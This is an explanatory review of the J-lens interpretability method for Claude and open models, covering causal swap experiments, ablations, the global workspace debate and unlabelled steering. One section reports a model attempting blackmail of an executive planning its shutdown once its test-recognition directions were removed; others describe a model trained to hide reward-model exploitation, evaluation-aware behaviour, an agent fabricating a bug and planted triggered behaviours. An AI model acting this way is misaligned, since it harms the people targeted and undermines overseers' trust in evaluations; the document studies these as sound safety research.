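
### Changing the recipe

Gurnee and colleagues varied the recipe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated the tests for finding concepts and for removing them.

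The formula differentiates the final layer, but their default lens uses the layer before it. With mean averaging, the lens found slightly more of the intermediate concepts this way. They suggest that the last block mainly adjusts the next-token prediction.

**Attention patterns.** Directions from a version that holds the attention weights constant sometimes had a larger effect on the model when removed.

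**Target positions.** A lens that uses only an activation's effect on the current position is closer to the logit lens. A lens can instead use only the effects on later positions, which isolates what the activation contributes to the rest of the text.

A few prompts or positions can have very large Jacobians. The median of each matrix entry is less sensitive to them than the mean. Another option is to remove outliers before averaging.

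Overall, the results were similar across these choices. Even with 10 prompts, the J-lens did better than the logit lens and the tuned lens, and using 1,000 improved it modestly. Leaving out positions where the next token was punctuation made no meaningful difference. These tests used one model and measured whether a known concept ranked highly, so they could miss errors in the rest of the list.

Changing the kind of context makes a larger difference. The "is known for" lens averages over subjects of one type, and one version subtracts the reference subjects' activations before applying the Jacobians. In a test with 61 French speakers, the median rank of "French" was 47 when the references were eight non-French people and 665 when they were eight French people. Without the subtraction, the median ranks were 64 and 55. Subtracting a reference removes whatever it shares with the activation,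 which may include the answer.

A single average may also be too coarse. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes a variant that sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each cluster, and combines the eight matrices using a signed weight for each. This keeps some differences between contexts but requires the researcher to make more choices.

### What the readout leaves out

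The J-lens has one vector per vocabulary token, so it can name only concepts with single-token names. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate entries, and "blackmail" appears only as the fragment "black". A reader has to infer the full terms from these pieces.

Gurnee and colleagues tried to extend the method to longer words with what they call a template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that the word would naturally continue. They averaged the activations at the end of these passages, subtracted the mean for all the other words, and multiplied the result by the inverse covariance matrix of the activations. A theorem called Stein's lemma motivates this. If x has a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, then for a smooth function g,

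E[∇g(x)] = Σ⁻¹ E[g(x)(x − μ)].

If g is the probability that the model outputs the word next, the left side is an average gradient, much like a J-lens vector, and the right side is close to the template. Real activations are not normally distributed, so the match is only approximate.

On 126 prompts with unspoken concepts of one to four tokens, the J-lens found far fewer of the longer concepts, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. But the template lens needs a few hundred forward passes for each word, and it sometimes shows the answer too early, as the tuned lens does. Another method, the oracle lens, trains two additional models to propose whole phrases. At one point in a story about blackmail, it produced "blackmail him by revealing". It needs much more compute than the other methods. After the activations were rescaled with their covariance, its phrases explained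 31% of their variance.

The readout also does not show how concepts relate to one another. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows that all three are active, but not that the model has assigned eight legs to the spider. A prompt in which "eight" describes something else could produce the same list.

At some positions, the top tokens make no sense to a reader. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether these tokens come from noise in the average, from concepts without a single-token name, or from meaningful content that people fail to recognise. They have not measured how often this happens, and published examples probably come from the readable cases.

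In roughly the first third of the layers, most readouts are noise. These layers may not yet have formed concepts that the model could put into words, or they may hold such concepts in a form that the average Jacobian does not capture, because it summarises the effect of many later layers with one matrix. Gurnee and colleagues found that the early layers' activations resemble one another and differ from those of the middle layers, which is consistent with both explanations.

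## Testing whether the averaged directions carry a model's reasoning

The J-lens might show "spider" while a model works out how many legs a web-spinning animal has, even if no later layer uses that direction. To test whether later layers use it, we have to change the activation along that direction and check whether the answer changes as the new concept implies. The experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* do this for Anthropic's Claude models. The paper makes three claims that need different evidence. The first is that J-lens directions have causal effects. The second is that they are privileged, meaning they matter more than other directions that encode the same concepts. The third and most ambitious is that they form a global workspace, a shared store that many parts of the model can read from and write to.

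### Changing an unspoken step

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the J-lens readout at the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activation at every token position, the top answer became 6, the number of legs on an ant, so the swap did more than make the model say "ant".

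A similar swap changed a rhyme the model had planned. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the J-lens showed "fight" before the second line began. Swapping "fight" for "light" made the line end in "morning light" instead, changing the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

The researchers then tested 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate concept, each time replacing that concept with a random one from the same category. A swap counted as a success only if the answer implied by the new concept ranked first. This happened in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With 50 questions, each rate has a standard error of 6 or 7 percentage points, so Haiku's lower score could be partly due to chance.

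Swapping "spider" and "ant" might have changed the answer only because the "spider" vector overlaps with the direction for "8" and the "ant" vector with the direction for "6", so that the swap inserted the answer itself. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly and compared the depths at which the two kinds of swap worked. If swapping the animals only inserted the answer, both should work at the same depth. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17% earlier.

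Arithmetic gives a clearer demonstration. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", Sonnet 4.5 has to compute 21 and then 42 before it reaches 49. Replacing 42 with 63 made 70 the top answer (63 + 7), while replacing 21 with 63 made 133 the top answer (63 × 2 + 7). The answer depended on which step 63 replaced, as we would expect if later layers carry out the remaining operations. However, swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to take place outside the J-space.

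Gurnee and colleagues also tested Opus 4.5 without using J-lens directions. They took the difference between the average activations for two values of an intermediate result and added it at one layer at a time. Changing the first intermediate result altered the answer at about 71% of the model's depth, and changing the second did so at about 79%. These were also the depths at which each number reached the top of the J-lens readout.

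### Using one swap for several questions

If later layers use a J-lens vector as a representation of a concept, the same swap should work for any question about that concept. Swapping France for China changed the answers to questions about the country's capital, language and continent. Gurnee and colleagues repeated this with countries, months, animals and number words, using four questions and 12 pairs of concepts for each category. The answer that fit the new concept ranked first in 76 of the 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap.

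Success rates differed widely between categories. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps succeeded, compared with 34 of the 96 month and animal swaps combined and none of the 48 number swaps. When a swap failed, the model usually gave the correct answer for the original concept. Before the swap, the activations aligned most closely with the J-lens vectors for countries and least closely with those for number words.

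Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for the failure with number words: the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them inside it along directions that don't match the vectors for single number words. The source of a number may also matter, since swaps in the arithmetic example worked for the results the model had computed but not for the 4 and the 17 in the prompt, though one prompt is too little evidence to settle this.

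### Comparing the J-space with the rest of a representation

A successful swap does not show whether other directions that encode the same concept would work as well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues first represented each intermediate concept without using the lens. For China, they averaged the activations from prompts with different clues implying China and different questions about it. They then subtracted the average for all the intermediate concepts to get a probe, a vector that represents the concept.

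The researchers split each probe into a J-space part, made from 25 J-lens vectors with non-negative weights, and a remainder. The J-space part typically explained 10–15% of the probe's variance, so it was roughly a third as long as the whole probe. They then swapped each part separately on 90 questions.

| What they swapped | Trials in which the implied answer ranked first |
|---|---|
| The two concepts' J-lens vectors | 60% |
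| The J-space part of the probes | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

The J-space part was about twice as effective as the remainder, although the remainder contains most of the variance. The last row suggests that the remainder works mainly by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space. But holding the J-space coordinates at their original values also keeps the original concept there. The result therefore shows that when the J-space contains China and the remainder contains France, the model's answer usually follows the J-space. The experiment didn't test what the remainder would do if the J-space contained neither country.

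Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the model's reports of its own choices. They asked it to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. This time they made every change to the activation the same size. Swaps along J-lens vectors put the new item among the top five outputs in 88% of trials. The figure was 59% for the J-space part of a separately derived concept vector and 5% for the rest of that vector.

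Some of this advantage follows from the definition of a J-lens vector. It is the direction that most raises a token's score on average, so we would expect it to be good at making the model say that token. This explanation is weaker for the 90 questions, because the answer to each was a different word from the concept.

In the middle layers, the next MLP also amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, but it did not amplify the directions that individual MLP units write to. This measurement has the same problem as the naming test, because directions with a strong average effect on the final layer are likely to have a strong effect on the next layer too. A stricter control would use directions with equally strong average effects on the final layer but no connection to particular words.

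Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1% of middle-layer attention heads that most strongly and accurately copied J-lens vectors between positions. They then added a concept's J-lens vector to the activations on a user's message, told the model that someone might have implanted a thought, and asked what it detected. Switching off the selected heads cut the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads did not reduce it. On ordinary text, switching off the selected heads changed the top next-token prediction at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

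### Tasks that do not depend on the swapped concept

If the J-space supports reasoning in particular, changing it should not disrupt more routine processing. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model several tasks for each of eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. At the tokens of the question, they replaced the J-lens vector for the passage's language with that of another language. For one Spanish passage, they used the French vector.

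| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway | Yes | Yes |

Across the eight passages, the answers to the first three kinds of question changed to match the swap on essentially every trial, but the continuations and the detection of a language switch hardly changed. The name of the language appeared in the J-lens readout at similar rates in every task, so a word's presence in the readout does not show that the model is using that concept for the task.

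The swap left the passage's tokens unchanged, so the model could still use their activations to continue in Spanish. It could have used them to name the language too, but its answer matched the swapped value instead. The two kinds of task must therefore use different information, even though both depend on the passage's language.

A second experiment involved line length. To continue a passage with fixed-width lines, the model needs some record of how many characters fit on each line. Number words were absent from the J-lens readout when the model continued the text, but they appeared when it was asked how long the line was. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties then changed its answer from 46 to 65. When the model was asked for the first letter of that number, the same swap changed its answer from F to S.

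The swap did not move the line breaks when the model continued the text, but this is weak evidence by itself because the readout contained no counts to swap. The model's correct line breaks are more informative, because it produced them with no count visible in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern in 11 passages.

Removing a concept's J-lens direction can also affect how a model follows one instruction much more than another. One prompt described a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked the model to name either the implied country or a different one. Across 63 such prompts, removing the implied concept's direction from the early part of the middle layers barely affected the model's ability to name that concept when asked to. But it made the model about five times as likely to name the concept when asked for a different one. Removing the direction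 of another concept from the same category had a much smaller effect.

### Removing the strongest directions

The swaps change one concept at a time. For a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each token position. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely output tokens, so that the test would not simply prevent the model from saying its answer. They tried this over three ranges of layers, and removing the directions over the widest range reduced accuracy on the two-step questions almost to zero. Next-token predictions on ordinary text changed much less at most positions.

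They then tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks.

| Effect of removing the directions | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none, even over the widest range of layers | Multiple-choice questions (MMLU), finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage (SQuAD), classifying sentiment, judging grammatical acceptability (CoLA) |
| Scores well below those of the intact Haiku 4.5 | Decoding a Caesar cipher, analogies, summaries, trivia questions (TriviaQA), multi-step questions, translation, writing sonnets |
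| Less harm when the model wrote out its working | School maths problems (GSM8K), with and without written steps |

The maths result fits the idea that the J-space holds intermediate steps. A model that writes down each step can read it back from the text and has less need to keep it in its activations.

The other results do not divide neatly into reasoning and routine processing. Scores fell sharply on TriviaQA, which mostly tests recall, but hardly changed on MMLU, which includes difficult questions. Most of the affected tasks require the model to write an answer in its own words, while most of the unaffected ones require it to choose or copy one. J-lens vectors also represent words that the model may say several tokens later, and the exemption covered only its likely outputs at the current position. Removing planned words could therefore damage a translation or a sonnet even if the model's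 reasoning survived.

The unaffected tasks may not be fully independent of the J-space either. About 25 J-lens vectors are active at a typical middle-layer position, so removing ten leaves more than half of them. Gurnee and colleagues call the unaffected tasks automatic, but they admit that they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space. They suggest that automatic processing in a language model could be defined as processing that does not depend on the J-space. The claim that automatic tasks do not need the J-space would then be true by definition.

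Still, these losses came from removing part of a component that accounts for at most about 10% of the activations' variance. Such a large effect makes it unlikely that J-lens readouts are only a by-product of processing that happens elsewhere.

If a model reasons silently with the same directions it uses for speech, then changing what it would say about a situation should change how it behaves there. Gurnee and colleagues also tested this prediction. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through various tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with reflections based on Anthropic's written principles for Claude. They trained only on the reflections and never asked for one during the evaluation.

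In one evaluation, the model had to summarise the progress of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and made one up. Training reduced the average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 means presenting the invented bug as real. Removing 176 J-lens directions related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 and left the untrained model's at 0.25. This is good evidence that the improvement depended on those directions.

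A second evaluation gave the model hidden instructions to deceive the user. Training reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing 63 related directions raised the trained model's score to 0.23. But the removal also raised the untrained model's score, from 0.38 to 0.48, so some of the change may be a general effect of removing words about ethics.

### Auditing a model that recognises a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave well only because it is being tested. Gurnee and colleagues looked for this in a scenario where Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The J-lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" as the model read the emails, and "leverage" and "threat" later.

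With the directions for "fake", "fictional" and related words removed, the model wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0 of 180. If the removal had no effect and all the runs were independent, the chance that all 13 attempts would occur in the runs with the directions removed would be about 1 in 10,000. But the runs used only six different prompts, so the result may not extend to other scenarios.

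The experiment shows that the model did not attempt blackmail partly because it recognised the test. This was not the only reason, since the modified model still declined in 93% of runs, often on ethical grounds. The experiment doesn't show how the model would behave in a real deployment. Gurnee and colleagues compared the modified runs only with unmodified ones, so we can't tell how much blackmail would result from removing the same number of unrelated directions.

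They also examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the systems that score its answers, and to hide this aim. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its J-lens readout even on unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in the J-lens readout of a model without this training, or in the logit lens readout of the trained model. Here the auditors already knew the hidden aim, which made the relevant words easier to pick out.

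### Tests by other researchers

Anthropic published code, prompts and fitted lenses for open models, so others can repeat the work. Most of the open-model examples so far concern the readout, which is easier to reproduce than the interventions. Anthropic also invited outside researchers to respond to the paper, and their responses are collected in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One response, by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model.

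By contrast, the LessWrong attempt to replicate the findings with GPT-2 failed. GPT-2 is far smaller than the Claude models, and Gurnee and colleagues say they do not know whether small models have a comparable J-space. The failure therefore limits how widely we can apply the findings, but it does not contradict the results on large models.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder test of the readout. To check whether a method can detect when a model silently recognises a test, we need to know when that recognition occurs. Asking the model would change the prompt, and the model may not recognise a benchmark question as a test.

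Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained a model, Qwen3.5-27B, to reveal when it believes it is being evaluated. They first fine-tuned it on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they hold this belief. They then trained it to stop mentioning evaluations in its written reasoning while keeping the symbol. When the system prompt identified the model as a member of this family, the symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU questions and 14.8% of answers to real user conversations. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, telling the model that the interaction was an evaluation raised the rate from 5.0% to 94.3%.

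They fitted a J-lens to the original Qwen model and built 22 scores from it. Each score was the total probability the lens gave to words about evaluation, in some cases minus the total for words about deployment or unrelated topics. The scores used activations from before the symbol appeared. None reliably separated the runs with the symbol from those without it. Ten linear probes also failed, as did a model trained to answer questions about activations.

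Gurnee and colleagues got a more favourable result on Claude Opus 4.6. They scored activations by how strongly the J-lens showed "fictional" and "simulation", then compared the scores with the output of a second method that translates activations into text. A position that the second method flagged as evaluation-aware had a higher J-lens score than an unflagged one about 85% of the time. But this measures agreement between two ways of reading activations, and both could be wrong in the same places. Donnelly and colleagues instead compared the lens with the model's behaviour.

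Their label is flawed because the symbol mostly tracked whether a prompt was formatted like an exam question. It appeared in at most 0.4% of runs in scenarios that tested an agent for misaligned behaviour, even when the prompt identified them as evaluations. The lens also came from the model before fine-tuning. Since three different methods failed, the difficulty may lie partly in the label or the task. Training may also have made the symbol an automatic response that bypasses the J-space, a possibility that Gurnee and colleagues raise for well-practised misaligned behaviour. That would be a serious limitation for auditing, because a blank readout would not rule out that the model had recognised the test.

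### The dispute over a global workspace

In global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space has a similar function, but they do not claim that it has the theory's full structure, and they take no position on whether the models have subjective experience. Dehaene and colleagues, who helped develop the theory, call the discovery a landmark, but they point out that the J-space has no dedicated units and that a transformer has no feedback loops within a single pass. They also asked for evidence of ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues responded by giving the model mixtures of two countries' embeddings. From about 38% of the model's depth, the activation usually settled close to one country or the other. The J-space's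 capacity is harder to compare with that of human working memory, which is usually estimated at three or four items. The J-space can hold about 25 active vectors, but when the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of them were present across the middle layers at a time, and one or two in any single layer. Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, in the same collection, consider the paper the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that this kind of research has produced, but they are unsure about parts of the case for a workspace and very unsure about subjective experience. The evidence for causal effects is strong in the Claude models, and the evidence that J-lens directions are privileged is fairly good, though it depends on the comparison. The workspace claim goes further, because the theory also describes separate specialised processes that compete for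 access, and Gurnee and colleagues do not show that the rest of the model is organised this way.

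## What averaging keeps and what it cancels

Averaging Jacobians across contexts can cancel an effect that is the strongest in every context. Suppose the Jacobian is diag(1, 3) in one context and diag(1, −3) in another. The second coordinate has three times the effect of the first in both contexts, but its effect changes sign, so the mean is diag(1, 0).

The average still gives the correct expected effects. If we push an activation along the second coordinate without knowing the context, the expected change in the output is zero, although the actual change is never zero. A J-lens vector is the best direction for its token in this average sense, and *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* shows that it is still the best when we add the same vector at every position of a prompt.

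Averaging can also hide a strong direction even when nothing changes sign. The mean of diag(3, 1) and diag(1, 3) is diag(2, 2), in which neither direction stands out. Ostrow and colleagues prove more generally that if many matrices have the same steeply falling gains, but in each matrix they are assigned in random order to a fixed set of directions, the gains of the mean all converge to one value.

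In the opening example, the average of JᵀJ is diag(1, 9), which restores the second coordinate. *JLD* (Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik, 2026) uses this average from a network trained on images to measure how different two pictures look. But JᵀJ contains no output directions, so we can't use it to read off words.

### Shared and context-specific effects

Ostrow and colleagues begin with a simplified model in which they can calculate what survives averaging. Let K(c, τ) be the Jacobian from a middle-layer state in context c to the final layer τ tokens later. Their lens J averages K over contexts and over lags from 1 to H. Unlike the standard J-lens, it leaves out a state's effect on its own position.

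Jacobian Analysis of Large Language Models expresses each K as a sum of modes. Each mode has an input direction, an output direction and a strength. It turns the part of a perturbation along the input direction into a response along the output direction. Shared modes have the same two directions in every context, while the directions of context-specific modes vary.

A shared mode's response can fade from one token to the next, at a rate μ, and can also rotate through an angle θ per token. Averaging over lags multiplies its strength by

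f = (1/H) Σ e^(τ(μ + iθ)), summed over τ from 1 to H.

With H = 64, a steady response keeps its full strength. A response that halves with every token keeps about 1.6%, and one that reverses at every token cancels completely.

Averaging shrinks context-specific modes if the model responds to the same input in unrelated directions in different contexts. Ostrow and colleagues measure the typical overlap between these responses with a number η between 0 and 1. They show that the averaged context-specific part is at most √η times as strong as the strongest shared mode, so at most 20% as strong when η = 0.04. The proof assumes that the context-specific responses in individual contexts are typically no stronger than that shared mode. They did not check this assumption in a language model.

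### Magnitude and coherence

Their main result does not need shared modes. For an input direction v of length 1, each K(c, τ) gives a response Kv, and the direction's weight in the lens is the length of the average response, ‖Jv‖. We can take this average in stages and record how much length each stage loses:

1. Average the lengths of all the individual responses. This is the magnitude, a = E‖Kv‖.
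2. Within each context, average the responses over lags to get a vector g. The average length of g, divided by a, is the lag coherence ρ_τ.
3. Average g over contexts. The length of the result, divided by the average length of g, is the context coherence ρ_c.

When we multiply the three quantities, the intermediate terms cancel:

a × (E‖g‖ / a) × (‖E g‖ / E‖g‖) = ‖E g‖ = ‖Jv‖.

The average of a set of vectors is never longer than their average length, so both coherences lie between 0 and 1. The direction with the largest product is the lens's strongest input direction.

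For example, suppose that all the responses to v lie along one output direction, so we can write each as a signed number.

| | Response at the next token | Response one token later | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context A | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Context B | 1 | −3 | −1 |

The magnitude is the average of 4, 2, 1 and 3, which is 2.5. The averages over lags have lengths 3 and 1, with a mean of 2, so the lag coherence is 2/2.5 = 0.8. The overall average is 1, so the context coherence is 1/2 = 0.5. The product, 2.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, is 1, which matches the overall average. If we average over contexts first, the lag coherence becomes 0.67 and the context coherence 0.6. The order of averaging therefore changes the two coherences but not their product.

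**Magnitude** is large if an effect grows through the layers or lasts for many tokens. A story's main character can affect hundreds of later words, while an open bracket may matter only until it is closed.

**Lag coherence** is high for a document's topic because the topic makes similar words more likely at every later position. Ostrow and colleagues contrast topic with word type. After an adjective, a noun may be likely at the next position and a verb at the one after, so the responses partly cancel when averaged.

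**Context coherence** is high if a direction has the same effect in different prompts. It falls when a prompt changes the rules, such as by announcing that "today is opposite day" (the paper's example). A direction that meant "repeat the second item on the list" would also have low context coherence, because it would promote "pear" in one prompt and "Tuesday" in another. This could be one reason the J-lens lists active concepts without showing how they relate.

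The identity holds for any collection of matrices, so it doesn't by itself show which directions in a language model are coherent. It also concerns the singular vectors of the average, while the J-lens uses one vector per token. Each J-lens vector is a weighted sum of the input singular vectors. The weight on each input vector is its gain times the dot product of its corresponding output direction with the token's unembedding vector. A strong, coherent direction therefore contributes little to any J-lens vector if its output direction has a small dot product with every token's unembedding vector.

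### Growth through the layers

Ostrow and colleagues relate magnitude to Lyapunov exponents, which describe how fast small disturbances grow or fade in a changing system such as the weather. If a disturbance grows eightfold in 12 steps, its exponent over that period is (ln 8)/12, or about 0.17, so it grows by about 19% per step. Lyapunov exponents are usually defined over an unlimited time. Because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, Ostrow and colleagues use the finite-time version, treating depth as time and token position as space.

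A singular value s of a Jacobian across T layers corresponds to an exponent of (ln s)/T. Similarly, the logarithm of a direction's magnitude divided by T gives its effective growth rate per layer. Growth makes less difference near the output, where the Jacobian is close to the identity. The exponents are rescaled singular values, so they add no new measurement, but they connect the lens to an established theory of how disturbances spread through time and space.

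### Sensitivity and variance

A direction can have a large weight in the lens even if activations hardly vary along it. Ostrow and colleagues prove this with a two-dimensional example much like the opening one, where the average keeps only the first coordinate. Suppose activations have a variance of 0.01 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. The direction that the lens keeps then accounts for about 1% of the variance. Swapping the two variances raises this to about 99% without changing the Jacobians. Every J-lens vector in this example is a multiple of (1, 0), so all of them together account for no more variance than that one direction does.

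So the J-space could have a large effect on behaviour even though it accounts for at most about 10% of the variance in Claude. But the proof doesn't explain why the share is so small, since it would also hold if the share were 90%.

In trained networks, sensitivity and variance may still be related. In the first of 12 blocks in their image network, Saini and colleagues selected the 64 directions, out of 384, with the largest mean squared effect on the output. These accounted for 78.7% of the total squared sensitivity and 33.7% of the variance, about twice the 16.7% expected for random directions. But at the last block, the most sensitive directions overlapped less with the highest-variance directions than random directions would.

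### Tests on an artificial language

Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process that produces visible tokens from hidden states. Their process has three independent states, each a position on a ring. At each step, a state usually moves by a fixed amount but sometimes jumps to a random position. In two of the three tests, the usual movement also includes some random drift. About one token in five reveals all three positions and the rest reveal none, so predicting well requires keeping track of the last revealed positions and estimating how the states have moved since.

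The best possible predictor for this process is the Bayes filter, a formula whose Jacobians the researchers could calculate exactly. They also trained two-layer transformers with a residual stream of width 128, which learned to predict as well as the filter. Each test varied one factor across the three states.

| Factor | What differed between the states | Predicted values |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | Persistence (the chance of avoiding a random jump): 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 | 0.82, 1.23, 1.50 |
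| Lag coherence | Movement per token: half a turn, a quarter turn, none | 0.24, 0.35, 1 |
| Context coherence | How often a visible key reverses the revealed position: 50%, 12.5%, never | 0, 0.75, 1 |

A state that makes half a turn per token moves to the opposite side of the ring at each token. Its responses therefore alternate in sign and mostly cancel when averaged.

The factors measured in the Bayes filter matched the formulas. For the transformers, whose outputs have a different scale, the theory predicts only the order in which the three states appear among the lens's directions. Each test used eight training runs. The order by magnitude was correct in every run. The order by lag coherence was correct in every run at the embedding layer and in all but one run between the two layers. A random order would be correct one time in six, so these results are good evidence for the theory in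 these small models.

The context-coherence test was noisier. The states appeared in the predicted order, but several of the lens's directions represented other things, mainly whether a token revealed the positions and how the keys were set. Measured coherence was much higher than predicted for the state at 0 and lower than predicted for the more coherent states. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may tend to extract information that doesn't depend on context.

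They also predicted when a stationary state's weight in the lens, which grows with its persistence, should overtake that of a moving state. If the moving state has a persistence of 0.95 and makes a quarter turn per token, their formula puts the crossing at a stationary-state persistence of about 0.65. In the Bayes filter, the crossing occurred where predicted. In 220 transformers, the average crossing differed from the prediction by up to about 0.07, in opposite directions at the two layers.

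Ostrow and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only toy models. They computed the Jacobians of four larger language models but did not measure the three factors in them, so their explanations of the findings on Claude are after the fact. For example, when Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to concentrate on one concept while solving something else, the J-lens showed that concept. Ostrow and colleagues attribute this to lag coherence, because the concept would stay present throughout the text. Measuring the three factors for J-lens vectors and for random directions in a large model would test such explanations more directly.

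### Lenses for fast-changing information

To recover effects that reverse from token to token, Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of lenses tuned to a frequency ω:

J_ω = E over contexts of (1/H) Σ e^(−iωτ) K(c, τ).

At ω = 0 this is the ordinary lens. At ω = π the weights alternate between −1 and 1, so a response that reverses sign at every token adds up, while a steady one cancels. In the lag-coherence test, each hidden state had the most weight when ω matched its rotation per token. However, the published results come from one training run.

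They suggest that such lenses could isolate syntax, which changes from word to word. But grammatical patterns rarely repeat after a fixed number of tokens, so a single frequency may not separate them. At most frequencies the matrix also has complex entries, so its output does not directly give each word a score.

The frequency-tuned lenses still average over contexts, so the second entries of diag(1, 3) and diag(1, −3) would cancel as before. Averaging over a narrower set of contexts, like the "is known for" prompts in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, could help if the effect is consistent across that set.

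### The lens as a least-squares fit

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, explain the J-lens as an approximate forecast. Let h be a middle-layer state, and let y be the average of the final-layer states at its position and all later ones. They treat y as a function f of h. The linear map (plus a constant) that predicts y with the smallest mean squared error has the slope

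W = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹.

If h is normally distributed, W equals the average Jacobian of f by Stein's lemma, which also motivates the template lens. In that case, the J-lens is the best linear forecast of the model's future final-layer states, with the constant term left out.

Ostrow and colleagues object that hidden states are far from normally distributed, because a few activations are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The function f(h) = h³ shows how much this can matter. If h is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative and the least-squares slope are both 3. If h is instead 0 in 99% of cases and otherwise 10 or −10, equally often, the variance is still 1 and the average derivative still 3, but the least-squares slope is 100 because the rare large values dominate the fit.

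Yan and colleagues derive a formula for this gap. They report that in Qwen3-8B, both the gap and the error left by even the best linear map shrink towards the output. They suggest this explains the lens's poor readouts in early layers. The total error they report is hard to interpret because it adds an error in predicted outputs to an error in slopes, which have different units.

Even if the states were normally distributed, the account would have another problem, because the final-layer states depend on other positions as well as on h. If a name appears twice and the model uses only the second mention, the state at the first mention still predicts the output. It can therefore have a large least-squares slope even though its derivative is zero. The J-lens's poor next-token predictions on Claude also count against the account, although that test did not cover the later positions that the J-lens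 averages over.

Yan and colleagues also measured how much each pair of positions contributes to the average, using the squared size of its Jacobian. A small share of pairs accounted for most of the total. Many of these pairs linked a position to itself or to a nearby one. Others involved a few positions that affected many later ones or responded to many earlier ones. Yan and colleagues associate these positions with important concepts, but attention sinks could produce a similar pattern.

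They then fitted lenses to selected pairs and counted the combinations of layer and position where a known intermediate concept was among the top ten tokens. These are the average counts over six sets of prompts for Qwen3-8B.

| Pairs used | Average count |
|---|---|
| All | 18.71 |
| Largest 50% | 18.60 |
| Largest 20% | 22.14 |
| Largest 10% | 22.00 |
| Largest 1% | 16.45 |
| Same position only | 17.07 |
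| Different positions only | 15.02 |

Keeping the largest 20% of pairs raised the average by about 18%, although the count for multi-step questions fell slightly. This evidence comes from one model and 200 fitting examples. The three-factor identity suggests that selecting pairs by their consistency across contexts might work better than selecting them by size, because large responses can cancel while small, consistent ones add up. Neither group tested this.

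## Finding directions that change behaviour

Steering usually starts with a behaviour that someone wants to produce. The standard method, Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), compares a model's activations on pairs of texts, where one text shows the behaviour and the other does not. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), for example, the two texts contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the answer that matches the behaviour and the other with the answer that doesn't. The steering vector is the average difference between the activations, and we add a multiple of it to the residual stream while the model generates text.

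CAA needs labelled examples, so it finds only the behaviours we thought to look for. The Jacobian allows a broader search because we can compute its right singular vectors from a single unlabelled prompt. These vectors (the input directions in its singular value decomposition) are the small changes at one layer that most affect a later layer. However, steering requires much larger changes than the ones these vectors describe.

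### MELBO

The search for steering vectors without labels began with large changes. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, introduced a method now known as MELBO. We choose a source layer and a later target layer. Let Δ(θ) be the change in the target layer's activations when we add the vector θ to the source layer at every token position. In its simplest form, MELBO fixes a length R and uses gradient ascent to find the direction v of length 1 that maximises

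‖Δ(Rv)‖².

This objective does not refer to any behaviour. Different random starting points can lead to different vectors, and keeping each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones adds variety.

One test used an arithmetic prompt that led Qwen-1.8B to guess its answers. Seven of 32 learned vectors made the model work through the problem in steps, and one of these raised accuracy on similar problems from 11% to 63%. Mack and Turner also trained models to give two odd responses to particular inputs, then ran the search on a prompt that triggered neither. Between 1% and 3% of the vectors produced each response. The search missed a subtler planted behaviour, in which one pair of numbers made the model multiply instead of add.

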